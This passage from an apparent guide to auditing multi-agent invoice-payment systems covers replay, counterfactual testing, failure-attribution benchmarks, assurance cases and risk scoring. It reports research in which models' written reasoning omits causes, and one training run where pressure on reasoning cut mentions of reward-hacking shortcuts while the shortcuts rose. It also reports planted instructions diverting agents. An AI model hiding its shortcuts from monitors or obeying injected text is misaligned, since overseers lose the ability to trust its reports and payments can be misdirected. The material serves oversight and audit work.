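Both figures depend on what counts as evidence. If the software accepted the shared note as evidence, it could treat the claims about credits and the amount as supported. H_rate would then fall to 20% and H_prop to zero, although the payment would be just as wrong. The software can check whether evidence supports a claim by looking for an exact match, testing whether the evidence implies the claim, or using a language model, which may make mistakes.

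The paper sets out methods and definitions. The full empirical study was still under way, so the paper reports no results on how many errors the contracts catch or how often the check on claims is wrong.

### What an agent's written reasoning can establish

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. This reasoning may help explain the overpayment, but it may also leave out a cause. Suppose the checking agent wrote on 9 June: "The goods total is $4,120 and the account matches, so the invoice can be paid." The note may have affected the result even though this reasoning doesn't mention it.

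Researchers have tested this by inserting an answer into a question and checking whether the model's reasoning mentions it. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) draws on earlier tests in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the inserted answer about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. Both models date from early 2025, and newer ones may do better. The problem also occurs without inserted answers. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes models that answer "yes" to both "Is X > Y?" and "Is Y > X?" and give reasoning to support each answer. It also describes others whose reasoning omits important parts of a decision.

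Training can make such omissions more common. A model in training sometimes earns a high score through a shortcut, such as a program that passes the tests without solving the problem. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run used to estimate the effect of putting direct pressure on the model's written reasoning. According to the results quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26% over the run, while words about shortcuts in its reasoning fell by 61%. The share of shortcuts the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

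Anyone who counted only the mentions would have concluded that the model was taking fewer shortcuts, when it was probably taking more. In a comparable run without this pressure on the reasoning, mentions stayed roughly constant, which suggests the pressure caused the drop. The run was not part of any production model, so the percentages don't describe Gemini 4 Argon.

According to a passage quoted in thezvi's *Gemini 4 Argon*, Google avoids training its models directly against the monitors that read their reasoning. A company that buys access to a model can't check this, but it can ask the vendor whether training penalised or rewarded the written reasoning. It should also ask whether the logs will contain the full reasoning or only a summary.

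Written reasoning is still useful as a lead. If the checking agent had mentioned the note, the reviewer could have looked for it in the context straight away. But something the agent doesn't mention may still be a cause, and any reason it gives needs support from another record or a test.

### Replaying a run

One such test is to run the step again. For this, the company has to store the model's settings, the contents of memory when the run began, and the date and time that the agents received, as well as the logged versions, contexts and tool results. Paduraru and colleagues add the random seed (the number that starts a program's sequence of random choices) and any faults that testers injected.

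The reviewer can then choose which parts to run again.

| What runs again | What it can test | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary code only, with recorded model outputs and tool results | Whether the approval rule would make the same decision | Reveals nothing about the model's choices |
| The model, with recorded tool results | What the model does with the same evidence | No recorded result exists if the model makes a new tool call |
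| The model and the tools, with a test payment interface | How the system handles the invoice today | The search pages and the database may have changed |

Recorded tool results are better for explaining the June payment because the model receives the same information as before and no money moves. A fresh run is better for checking a repair, but if it pays Alder correctly, the reason could be either the repair or a correction someone has since made to the supplier database.

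A hosted model may answer differently even when its context is identical. Models usually choose among likely words at random, and the vendor may not let customers fix the random seed. The vendor may also have changed or withdrawn the version that ran in June. Even with the random choice turned off, small rounding differences on the vendor's servers can change a word and everything after it. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) warn in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* that an exact repeat may be unavailable for hosted models. The reviewer can instead run the step many times and compare how often each result occurs.

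Replay errors can also be hard to detect, because replays can agree with each other and still differ from the original run. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved the state of a simulated environment, in which tools failed at random, at 24 points. They then restored it and let a fixed program continue, with no language model involved. Five restored copies always agreed with each other, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 cases when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved state had omitted the current position in the random number sequence. When the researchers restored that too, all 24 cases matched the original run.

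The final outcome was the same in every case, so comparing outcomes would not have revealed the problem. Before changing anything, the reviewer should replay the run and compare the replay with the original record step by step.

### Changing one input

The reviewer can test whether the note caused the overpayment by repeating the checking step with and without the note. *Beyond Skill Evolution* (2026) recommends keeping everything before a decision fixed and changing only the context at that point. Rerunning the whole task takes more computation, and the results are harder to interpret because the runs may differ for reasons unrelated to the note.

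The reviewer replaces the note with an irrelevant one of the same length, because deleting it would also shorten the context, which could itself affect the model.

| Context (constructed) | Reruns | Reruns that return $4,120 |
|---|---|---|
| Original note | 20 | 14 (70%) |
| Irrelevant note of the same length | 20 | 1 (5%) |

The 65-percentage-point difference is strong evidence that the note made the overpayment much more likely. The note didn't make the overpayment certain, which fits the one credit that the system handled correctly despite it. The single overpayment without the note suggests that the agent sometimes uses the goods total anyway. Deleting the note would therefore not fully fix the problem, and it would be safer to have ordinary code compare the amount with the invoice.

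Pakhomov and Nijkamp list other useful changes. The reviewer could correct the note, add it to a run that didn't have it, or keep its text but present it as an email from the supplier. In one experiment they cite, changing only the labelled source of a false claim shifted the models' correction rate by 23 to 93 percentage points.

Changing the context doesn't undo what has already happened outside it. If the note had also led someone to edit Alder's payment terms in the database, removing the note would leave the edited terms in place, and the reviewer would underestimate the note's effect. The result also applies only to the model version tested. If the vendor has withdrawn the June version, the reviewer can test how the new one responds to the note, but can only infer what happened in June.

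*Causal Agent Replay* (2026) automates a related method. It reruns one step many times and measures how the final outcomes change. The paper validates the method on synthetic cases with known causes, so it is still unclear how well it works on real agents.

### Can a model find the step that caused a failure?

Testing every step this way would be slow for a run of several hundred steps. A faster option is to give the record to a language model and ask which step caused the failure. Three projects from 2025 studied how well models can analyse failed runs.

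- Who&When contains 184 failed runs. According to *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026), they come from two agent systems that used GPT-4o, and each has a label for the earliest critical error. In the original 2025 experiments, the best method for finding the step was right 14.2% of the time. The best method for finding the responsible agent was right 53.5% of the time.
- MAST sorts failures into types instead of looking for a decisive step. Its researchers derived 14 types from 150 runs, and people who applied them independently agreed closely (a kappa of 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement). Pakhomov and Nijkamp point out that MAST also found verification failures in many successful runs, so finding one in a failed run doesn't establish that it caused the failure.
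- TRAIL asks a model to find and classify the errors in 148 long traces. The best model in the original tests, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 11% for getting both the location and the type right.

Newer models do much better on Who&When. Zheng, Wu and colleagues tested several in October for *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026). GPT-5.6 Terra found the right step in 52% of short runs (9 steps on average). Claude Opus 4.8 did best on longer runs (29 steps on average), with 39%. Naming the right agent is easier, and Claude Opus 5 did so in 82% of the longer runs. Judging by the percentages, there were only 28 longer runs, so small differences between models mean little.

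The record also limits what a model can find. Who&When contains what the agents wrote but not everything they received. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, estimate that at least 21% of its failures are impossible to attribute reliably from outputs alone. They built TraceElephant, a benchmark of 220 failed runs with full inputs and settings. Their main method found the right step 30% of the time with the full record, but only 17% without the inputs and settings. Letting it rerun parts of the system raised the 30% to 33%. The models they tested, including GPT-4o and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, are now old, but there is no reason to expect newer ones to recover unrecorded inputs.

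People don't always agree on the right answer either. The experts who labelled TraceElephant reached only moderate to substantial agreement on the step before they discussed uncertain cases. Under their rules, if a later component was responsible for catching an error and missed it, the label goes to that component. Other researchers might label the original error instead, so either the March note or the June check could be a reasonable choice in the Alder case.

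*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) avoids labels by testing whether a diagnosis leads to a repair. A model reads a failed run, picks one step and proposes a different action. The software restores the run to that point, carries out the new action and lets the original agent continue five times. It then does the same with the agent's original action, to find out how often the agent would have succeeded anyway. If four of five runs succeed with the new action and one of five with the old one, the score is 80 − 20 = 60 points.

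The best of 13 recent models, Grok 4.7, averaged 51.3 points over 62 failures, though its lead over the others was not statistically reliable. Five of the failures were not repaired by any model. The tests used a simulated back office with exact restoration, and the failures came from deliberately small models, so results could be worse in a real accounts department. A repair can also succeed without fixing the original cause. Ordinary code that corrected the amount just before payment would have fixed Alder's invoice but left the note in memory.

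Models that were good at explaining failures weren't always good at preventing them. GPT-6.1 Sol was among the best models at diagnosing finished runs, but the weakest of five at intervening during a run. A builder who plans to use a model as a live supervisor should therefore test it in that role.

Automated attribution can help a reviewer decide where to look first, especially which agent's records to read. Its answer is not reliable enough to count as a finding, since even the best model in the October tests identified the wrong step in about 60% of the longer runs. The reviewer should check the identified step against the records and, where possible, rerun it with the suspected cause removed.

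## Turning gaps into a judgement on the design

The reviewer now has a list of gaps, and the company wants to know whether it can keep paying invoices this way. Some gaps put money at risk, while others only slow down an investigation, so the reviewer has to describe each one so that the company can compare them.

### Writing a finding

*Additional GAGAS Requirements for Conducting Financial Audits*, part of the US Government Accountability Office's auditing standards, divides a finding into four elements: the criteria (what should be true), the condition (what the auditor found), the cause and the effect. For an agentic system, a finding should also state whether the company can undo the agent's actions, because the agent may act before anyone notices a problem.

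The Calder Print payment, which changed after the accounts manager had approved it, could lead to this finding:

| Element | Content (constructed) |
|---|---|
| Claim affected | No payment above $5,000 leaves without a person's approval |
| Missing link | Nothing ties the approval to the amount and account that the interface uses |
| Evidence | The manager approved $6,200 to one account, and the interface sent $8,900 to another. In a test, the reviewer edited five approved payments and the interface sent all five |
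| Cause | The interface stores approval as a yes or no and keeps it when someone edits the payment |
| Possible harm | A stranger's email can redirect an approved payment |
| Can the company undo it? | Only if the bank recovers the money in time |
| Remedy | The interface compares a fingerprint of the payment with the approved one and refuses if they differ. The reviewer then repeats the test |

The cause needs particular care because it determines the remedy. If the stated cause were "the payment agent edited the payment", the builders might just instruct the agent not to do that, and the interface would still accept an edited payment from any component.

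### Ranking four findings

*Communicating Results of Internal Audit Services*, a guide from the Institute of Internal Auditors, bases a finding's significance on the likelihood and impact of the risk. IMDA lists factors that affect each for agents. Impact depends on, among other things, the tolerance for error, access to sensitive data and whether the company can reverse the action. Likelihood rises with the agent's autonomy, the complexity of the task and exposure to outside systems.

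| Finding (constructed) | Likelihood | Impact | Can the company undo it? | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A payment can change after approval | High, because an ordinary email can trigger it | Money goes to a fraudster | Rarely | High |
| 12 payments in the ledger have no trace | It has already happened | Unknown | Depends on the cause | High until explained |
| Some search queries contain a supplier's bank account number | Moderate: 3 of 100 queries | The search firm holds data it doesn't need | No, it can only ask the firm to delete the data | Medium |
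| The orchestrator's lookups of suppliers' phone numbers leave no log entry | Certain, on every run | An investigation takes slightly longer | There is nothing to undo | Low |

The fourth gap occurs most often but matters least, because the lookup changes nothing and the phone number also appears in the orchestrator's logged context, which partly fills the gap. An untraced payment, by contrast, has moved money, and the company can't tell whether it needs to get that money back. *What is a Baseline?*, from Singapore's Government Technology Agency (GovTech), warns that in high-stakes work a lack of traceability can prevent people from investigating an incident.

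An unlogged read can be more serious. If the missing entry were the checking agent's lookup of the account on file, the company would have no proof that the accounts were compared. An unlogged read of sensitive data could also be the first step in a leak if the agent can send messages.

A finding can also rank high before anyone has lost money. The IIA gives the example of an accounts payable department that often doesn't match invoices to purchase orders and delivery records. This might rank high because it makes errors and fraud more likely. The guide adds that one high-rated finding may outweigh several low-rated ones in the overall conclusion, so the reviewer shouldn't simply count findings.

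### Choosing a remedy

| Remedy | What it achieves | What it leaves | Where it fits (constructed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add a record | The company can explain the action afterwards | The action can still go wrong | Phone number lookups |
| Restrict a tool | The agent can no longer take the action | The agent may lose something it needs | A search tool that accepts only a registered company name |
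| Fix the workflow | Ordinary code carries out the step every time | Cases the builders didn't plan for | Comparing fingerprints before each payment |
| Require approval | A person can stop the action | Tired or hurried approvers | A change to a supplier's bank account |
| Refuse deployment | The agent causes no harm | The work still needs doing | Automatic payment while 12 payments remain unexplained |

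Adding a record is usually the easiest remedy to agree on, but it doesn't prevent harm. For prevention, IMDA generally prefers limits that the system enforces to limits written in an agent's instructions. For example, builders should remove an agent's access to any tool it shouldn't use. IMDA makes an exception for risks that are hard to define in fixed rules, such as harmful content, where a model may be the better safeguard. It also suggests blocking an action by default when the person who should decide whether to approve it is unreachable.

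Refusal can apply to part of a system. IMDA describes how Dayos, a Singapore-based automation company, introduced an agent for its own IT requests. Dayos scored each type of request by how bad a mistake would be, whether someone could reverse it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. The agent handles about 60% of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a selection every two weeks. For another 30%, it proposes a fix that an engineer must approve. It doesn't handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes. The case study gives no error rates, so it doesn't show how well this division worked. The invoice company could similarly let its agents prepare payments and have a clerk send them.

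### An assurance case and the gap that defeats it

An assurance case links a claim to evidence through a stated argument. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) explains why a case needs all three. A claim without evidence has no basis, and evidence without a claim is unfocused. Without a sound argument connecting the two, the case only appears to provide assurance.

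Suppose the builders claim that "every payment can be traced to an authorised request". A short case for one quarter could have four steps.

| Step in the argument (constructed) | Evidence |
|---|---|
| 1. Every payment leaves through the payment interface | The system's configuration contains only one credential for the bank |
| 2. The interface refuses any request without a run identifier and a valid grant | It rejected test requests that lacked one or the other |
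| 3. Every run identifier leads to a source document and a grant from a named person | The reviewer followed the links for every payment that the interface logged |
| 4. Nobody has changed the records | The latest hash matches the one the auditor holds |

If all four steps are true, the claim follows. But the ledger contains 12 payments without a trace, so at least one step must be false. The reviewer asks the bank which credentials can be used to order payments, and the bank lists two. The second belongs to an old refund program that nobody had mentioned. Steps 2 to 4 are still true, but they apply only to payments that pass through the interface. The claim covers "every payment", so a single refund made outside the interface makes it false.

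A defeater is a reason to doubt a step in an assurance case. The builders can remove this one by cancelling the second credential and sending refunds through the interface. They could also narrow the claim to "every payment through the interface", which would be accurate but give the company no assurance about refunds.

Real cases are much larger. *Automating Quality Assessment with NLP of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (2026) uses 171 AI-generated defeaters for two industrial cases: one for a car's adaptive cruise control, with 317 elements, and one for the system that protects CERN's Large Hadron Collider, with 506. One defeater is that a part is a single point of failure, so the case needs evidence that the part is reliable. A model can help a reviewer think of such objections, but someone still has to judge whether each one is valid.

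Assurance cases for agentic systems also go out of date faster. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026) points out that traditional cases assume that the system and the evidence are fairly stable and that people manage changes. All three assumptions are weaker with agents, so the paper calls for the argument to track delegated authority, changed assumptions, remaining unknowns and events that would invalidate it. In the invoice case, issuing a new bank credential would be one such event, because it could immediately make step 1 false.

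### A complete trail to an unjustified decision

Even if the assurance case holds, a payment can be traceable and still wrong. The records for Alder Signs show how a misleading note led the system to pay $4,120 instead of $3,120, but a better record would not have made the payment correct. *An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes* (Brömme, 2026) separates 14 kinds of claim that records might support, such as where data came from or that someone approved an action. It treats as a recurring limitation that such records do not establish whether the content is true or makes sense.

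Azarang adds a level above provenance and traceability, called justifiability. It is about whether the evidence available at the time supported the step, and it is the only level at which a check can refuse. Azarang applies it to the release of an AI system, which is justifiable when four conditions hold:

- The software that the builders tested is the software they released.
- The model version, instructions, tools and other settings are also the same, apart from declared differences such as the name of the environment.
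- The test results came from that configuration and not from an earlier one.
- Someone entitled to approve the release approved this version, and did so in the right order relative to the evidence.

Suppose the finance director approves a new version of the invoice system on Monday and the tests finish on Tuesday. The record correctly links the version, the approval and the passed tests. The release is still unjustified, because the director approved it before the evidence existed. Comparing the two timestamps would reveal this, but Azarang found no platform or framework that does so.

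The comparison is impossible if the platform doesn't record approvals. In Azarang's survey, 13 of 20 platforms for building and releasing software record by default who approved a release and when, but only 8 of 27 platforms for serving models and running agents do. Records of test results are weaker, because evidence formats may have an optional field for the version tested, but nothing fills it in by default.

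These counts come from vendors' documentation. One researcher conducted the survey and used AI to grade each platform twice, the second time without access to the first grades. The two rounds agreed on approval records for only 16 of the 27 model and agent platforms, so the figure of 8 is less certain than the survey's main finding that no platform identifies the full configuration by its contents. Azarang also didn't test the four conditions on a running agentic system, and the conditions don't cover whether the approver thought about the decision.

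The same idea can apply to a single payment. Before the money is sent, ordinary code could check that the amount matches the invoice, that the account matches the supplier database, and that any approval covers both the amount and the account and came after those two checks. This would have stopped the Alder overpayment, whereas the trace was only useful for finding the cause afterwards.

### Combining results with TAIP

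A company with hundreds of agents can't write a separate report on each one every week. *Trustworthy AI Posture (TAIP)* (Lupo, Vo and Locke, 2026) proposes a method for combining test results automatically. The method breaks a claim into objectives, risks and tests. Each test produces a success rate. At each level above the tests, the method takes a weighted average of the results below and compares it with a threshold. The same calculation can continue from a claim to a system, an organisation and a group of organisations.

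Their worked example is a fictional firm with 2,000 staff that uses Microsoft 365 Copilot and a custom agent called PolicyHelper. The firm claims that both systems protect data and resist manipulation.

| Branch | Test scores (weights) | Result | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data protection | File labels 0.78 (0.35), leak prevention 0.85 (0.35), logging 0.95 (0.20), control of other AI apps 0.90 (0.10) | 0.85, pass | 0.80 |
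| User interaction | Planted instructions 0.70 (0.50), protection during use 0.80 (0.30), access control 0.90 (0.20) | 0.77, fail | 0.80 |

The score of 0.70 means that planted instructions succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts. The first branch has a weight of 0.60 and the second 0.40, so the total is

0.60 × 0.85 + 0.40 × 0.77 = 0.818

or 81.8%. The board's threshold is 80%, so the overall result is "Green with Exceptions". The method records the failed branch and requires a repair, but the headline is still green.

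The weights allow much worse results to pass. If every data protection test scored 1.0, planted instructions could succeed in 8 of 10 attempts and the total would still be 80.8%. Lupo and colleagues acknowledge that averages can hide local failures, and they rely on the exception records to keep those failures visible. They are stricter when they compare assurance frameworks, where they don't let strength in one area make up for weakness in another. A company using TAIP could apply the same principle by never marking a claim green while a high-priority branch is failing.

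The example shows how the calculation works but does not test whether it predicts harm. TAIP also reached the "posture-ready" level, which none of 13 earlier frameworks did, but its developers designed the scale themselves. They acknowledge that this could favour TAIP.

### Why passes don't add up

A stricter rule for failed branches would still miss problems that appear in no single test. Consider two permissions in the invoice system:

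- The reading agent can write to the shared notes. The reviewer rates this low, because notes don't pay anyone.
- The payment agent can read the shared notes. The reviewer rates this low too, because only the checking agent is supposed to write them.

Together, the two permissions let a stranger's text flow from an email into a payment. Rating each permission separately as low, or passing each one in TAIP, would hide this high-priority finding.

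*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (Franco and Gershenson, 2026) uses a mathematical model to show that agents proved safe on their own can be unsafe as a group. *Delegated Misalignment* (2026) similarly found, in tests on six leading models, that safe behaviour as individuals did not carry over to groups in which one agent delegates to another.

Franco and Gershenson also prove that no algorithm can decide, for every possible agent with general computing tools, whether it will ever run a dangerous program. Their proof imagines an agent that runs a harmless program and starts a dangerous one only if the first finishes. Predicting what this agent will do means predicting whether an arbitrary program will finish, which no algorithm can always do. If the agent's context, the values in it and the running time are all limited, the question has an answer, but finding it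 can take too long. A tester who can only observe the agent's choices may need

(B + 1)ᴸ + L − 1

observations, where L is the number of entries in the context and B + 1 is the number of values each can take. With six entries and ten possible values, that is 1,000,005.

These are worst cases over all possible agents, so a builder who claims to have verified an agent's safety in general should explain which limits make that possible. They don't rule out proving a specific property of one system with restricted tools, such as that the payment interface never sends an unapproved payment above $5,000.

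For the invoice system, the reviewer can test paths as well as components. If the system has four untrusted sources (emails, PDFs, search pages and notes) and three sinks (payments, search queries and database writes), there are 12 source-sink pairs to examine. The reviewer can give each pair its own result, based on tests of the whole system.

Tests that pass can also depend on the same evidence. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) warns against pooling evidence without considering shared causes of failure. Suppose one test checks that every logged payment has an invoice, and another checks that each has an approval. If a payment is missing from the log, both tests still pass.

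### When a vendor withholds access

Suppose a vendor runs the checking agent and won't disclose its instructions or run records. The reviewer has three options, and the right one depends on the claim.

| Claim (constructed) | Evidence available | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Money goes only to the account on file | The company's own code sets the account, and tests with a wrong account fail | Accept the other evidence |
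| The checking agent detects duplicate invoices | It caught 19 of 20 planted duplicates in September | Narrow the claim to that test and period |
| The vendor deletes invoice text after 30 days | A sentence in the contract | Record that no opinion is possible |

The first claim still holds because the vendor's agent can't affect the result. Moving a decision from an agent into the company's own code therefore also makes the company less dependent on the vendor's openness.

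Records supplied by a vendor need checking too. Under GAO's *Requirements* for evidence, auditors assess whether computer-processed data is complete and accurate enough for its purpose, regardless of whether they received it or extracted it themselves. A reviewer can send ten test invoices through the system and see whether all ten appear in the vendor's export. If any are missing, the export is incomplete. Even if all ten appear, other records could still be missing.

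The reviewer should report "no opinion" separately from a failure and explain how the missing access affects the conclusion. When restricted access to records keeps auditors from meeting GAO's requirements, GAO expects them to document the effect on their conclusions. If the company needs the 30-day deletion to meet a legal duty, a "no opinion" result on it may be reason enough not to send the vendor any invoices.

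IMDA suggests that companies ask vendors how they handle data and request technical features such as separate identities for agents and logs of tool calls. If these are lacking, a company should consider another supplier, an in-house system or a narrower use without sensitive data. The company has the most bargaining power before it signs the contract.

### Changes that should reopen the review

A conclusion applies to the version that the reviewer examined. It should therefore state which changes would require new work, and how much.

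| Change | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| New model, or a new version under the same name | Tests of whole runs and of paths to payments |
| New tool, or a new description of an existing one | The map, and every path through the tool |
| Reworded instructions | A fixed set of automated runs, and more if the wording concerns checks or payments |
| New memory source, or a new agent that can write to or read from memory | Paths through memory |
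| New permission or credential | The map of possible flows, and the record of who granted it |
| New approval rule or limit | Tests just below, at and just above the limit |
| New use, such as invoices in foreign currencies | The claims themselves |
| An incident, or a flow that isn't on the map | Every claim that relied on its absence |

Version 1.5 of IMDA's framework, published in May 2026, classifies such triggers as technical, environmental, performance or regulatory. It also suggests matching the depth of the review to the risk. Minor changes, such as refinements to a prompt, may need only a light review. A new model or a change in autonomy may need a full one, and a critical change that affects high-stakes decisions may require reassessing the risks immediately.

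IMDA's approach is easier to sustain than Reid and colleagues' rule of treating a reworded agent as a new one, but the size of an edit is a poor guide to its risk. Changing "pay suppliers whose account matches" to "pay verified suppliers" alters only a few words but could remove the system's most important check. A reasonable compromise is to run the automated tests after every edit and involve a person when the edit affects a path to a payment.

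The company also has to know when something changes. Each day, it can compute its own fingerprint of the model version, instructions, tools, permissions and settings, and alert the reviewer if the fingerprint has changed. A vendor may still change a hosted model without changing its version name, so the company should also rerun a few fixed test invoices every week.

### What fuller tracing costs

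More records take more time to review. At 150 invoices a week and 20 model calls per invoice, the system makes 3,000 calls a week. If an automatic monitor wrongly flags 1% of them and each alert takes ten minutes to check, someone spends five hours a week on false alarms. If the monitor checks only the 150 payment requests at the same error rate, that falls to about 15 minutes. IMDA recommends giving priority to high-risk activities such as payments and database updates. The company can still log the other calls and read them only when it investigates a problem.

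Logging can also slow the system down. If a run creates 60 log entries and waits 50 milliseconds for the log store to confirm each one, it takes three seconds longer. The delay doesn't matter for an invoice due in 30 days, but a customer waiting for a chatbot would notice it. The builders could make the system wait for confirmation only before payments and other actions that are hard to undo.

Privacy is harder to protect. According to IMDA, agents that share context and memory are more likely to log sensitive data by accident. One remedy is to keep the data away from the agents. IMDA describes a payroll agent at Terminal 3, a Hong Kong company that sells privacy infrastructure. Salaries and bank details stay inside protected hardware, and the agent receives only reference codes for employees and general reasons for any problems, so logs of its context don't contain the details. The invoice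 system can't fully copy this design, because a model has to read the account number in the PDF. Ordinary code could then replace the number with a reference code, keeping it out of later contexts and their logs.

In return, the company gets faster and more complete answers when something goes wrong. In the Alder case, links between notes and payments let the reviewer find a second overpayment that nobody had reported. Without the links, someone would have had to reread every Alder payment since March, and might not have thought to. The company can judge each proposed field by asking which claim it supports or which likely question it would answer. The builders can leave out a field that does neither, since it would add data to protect and text to search.
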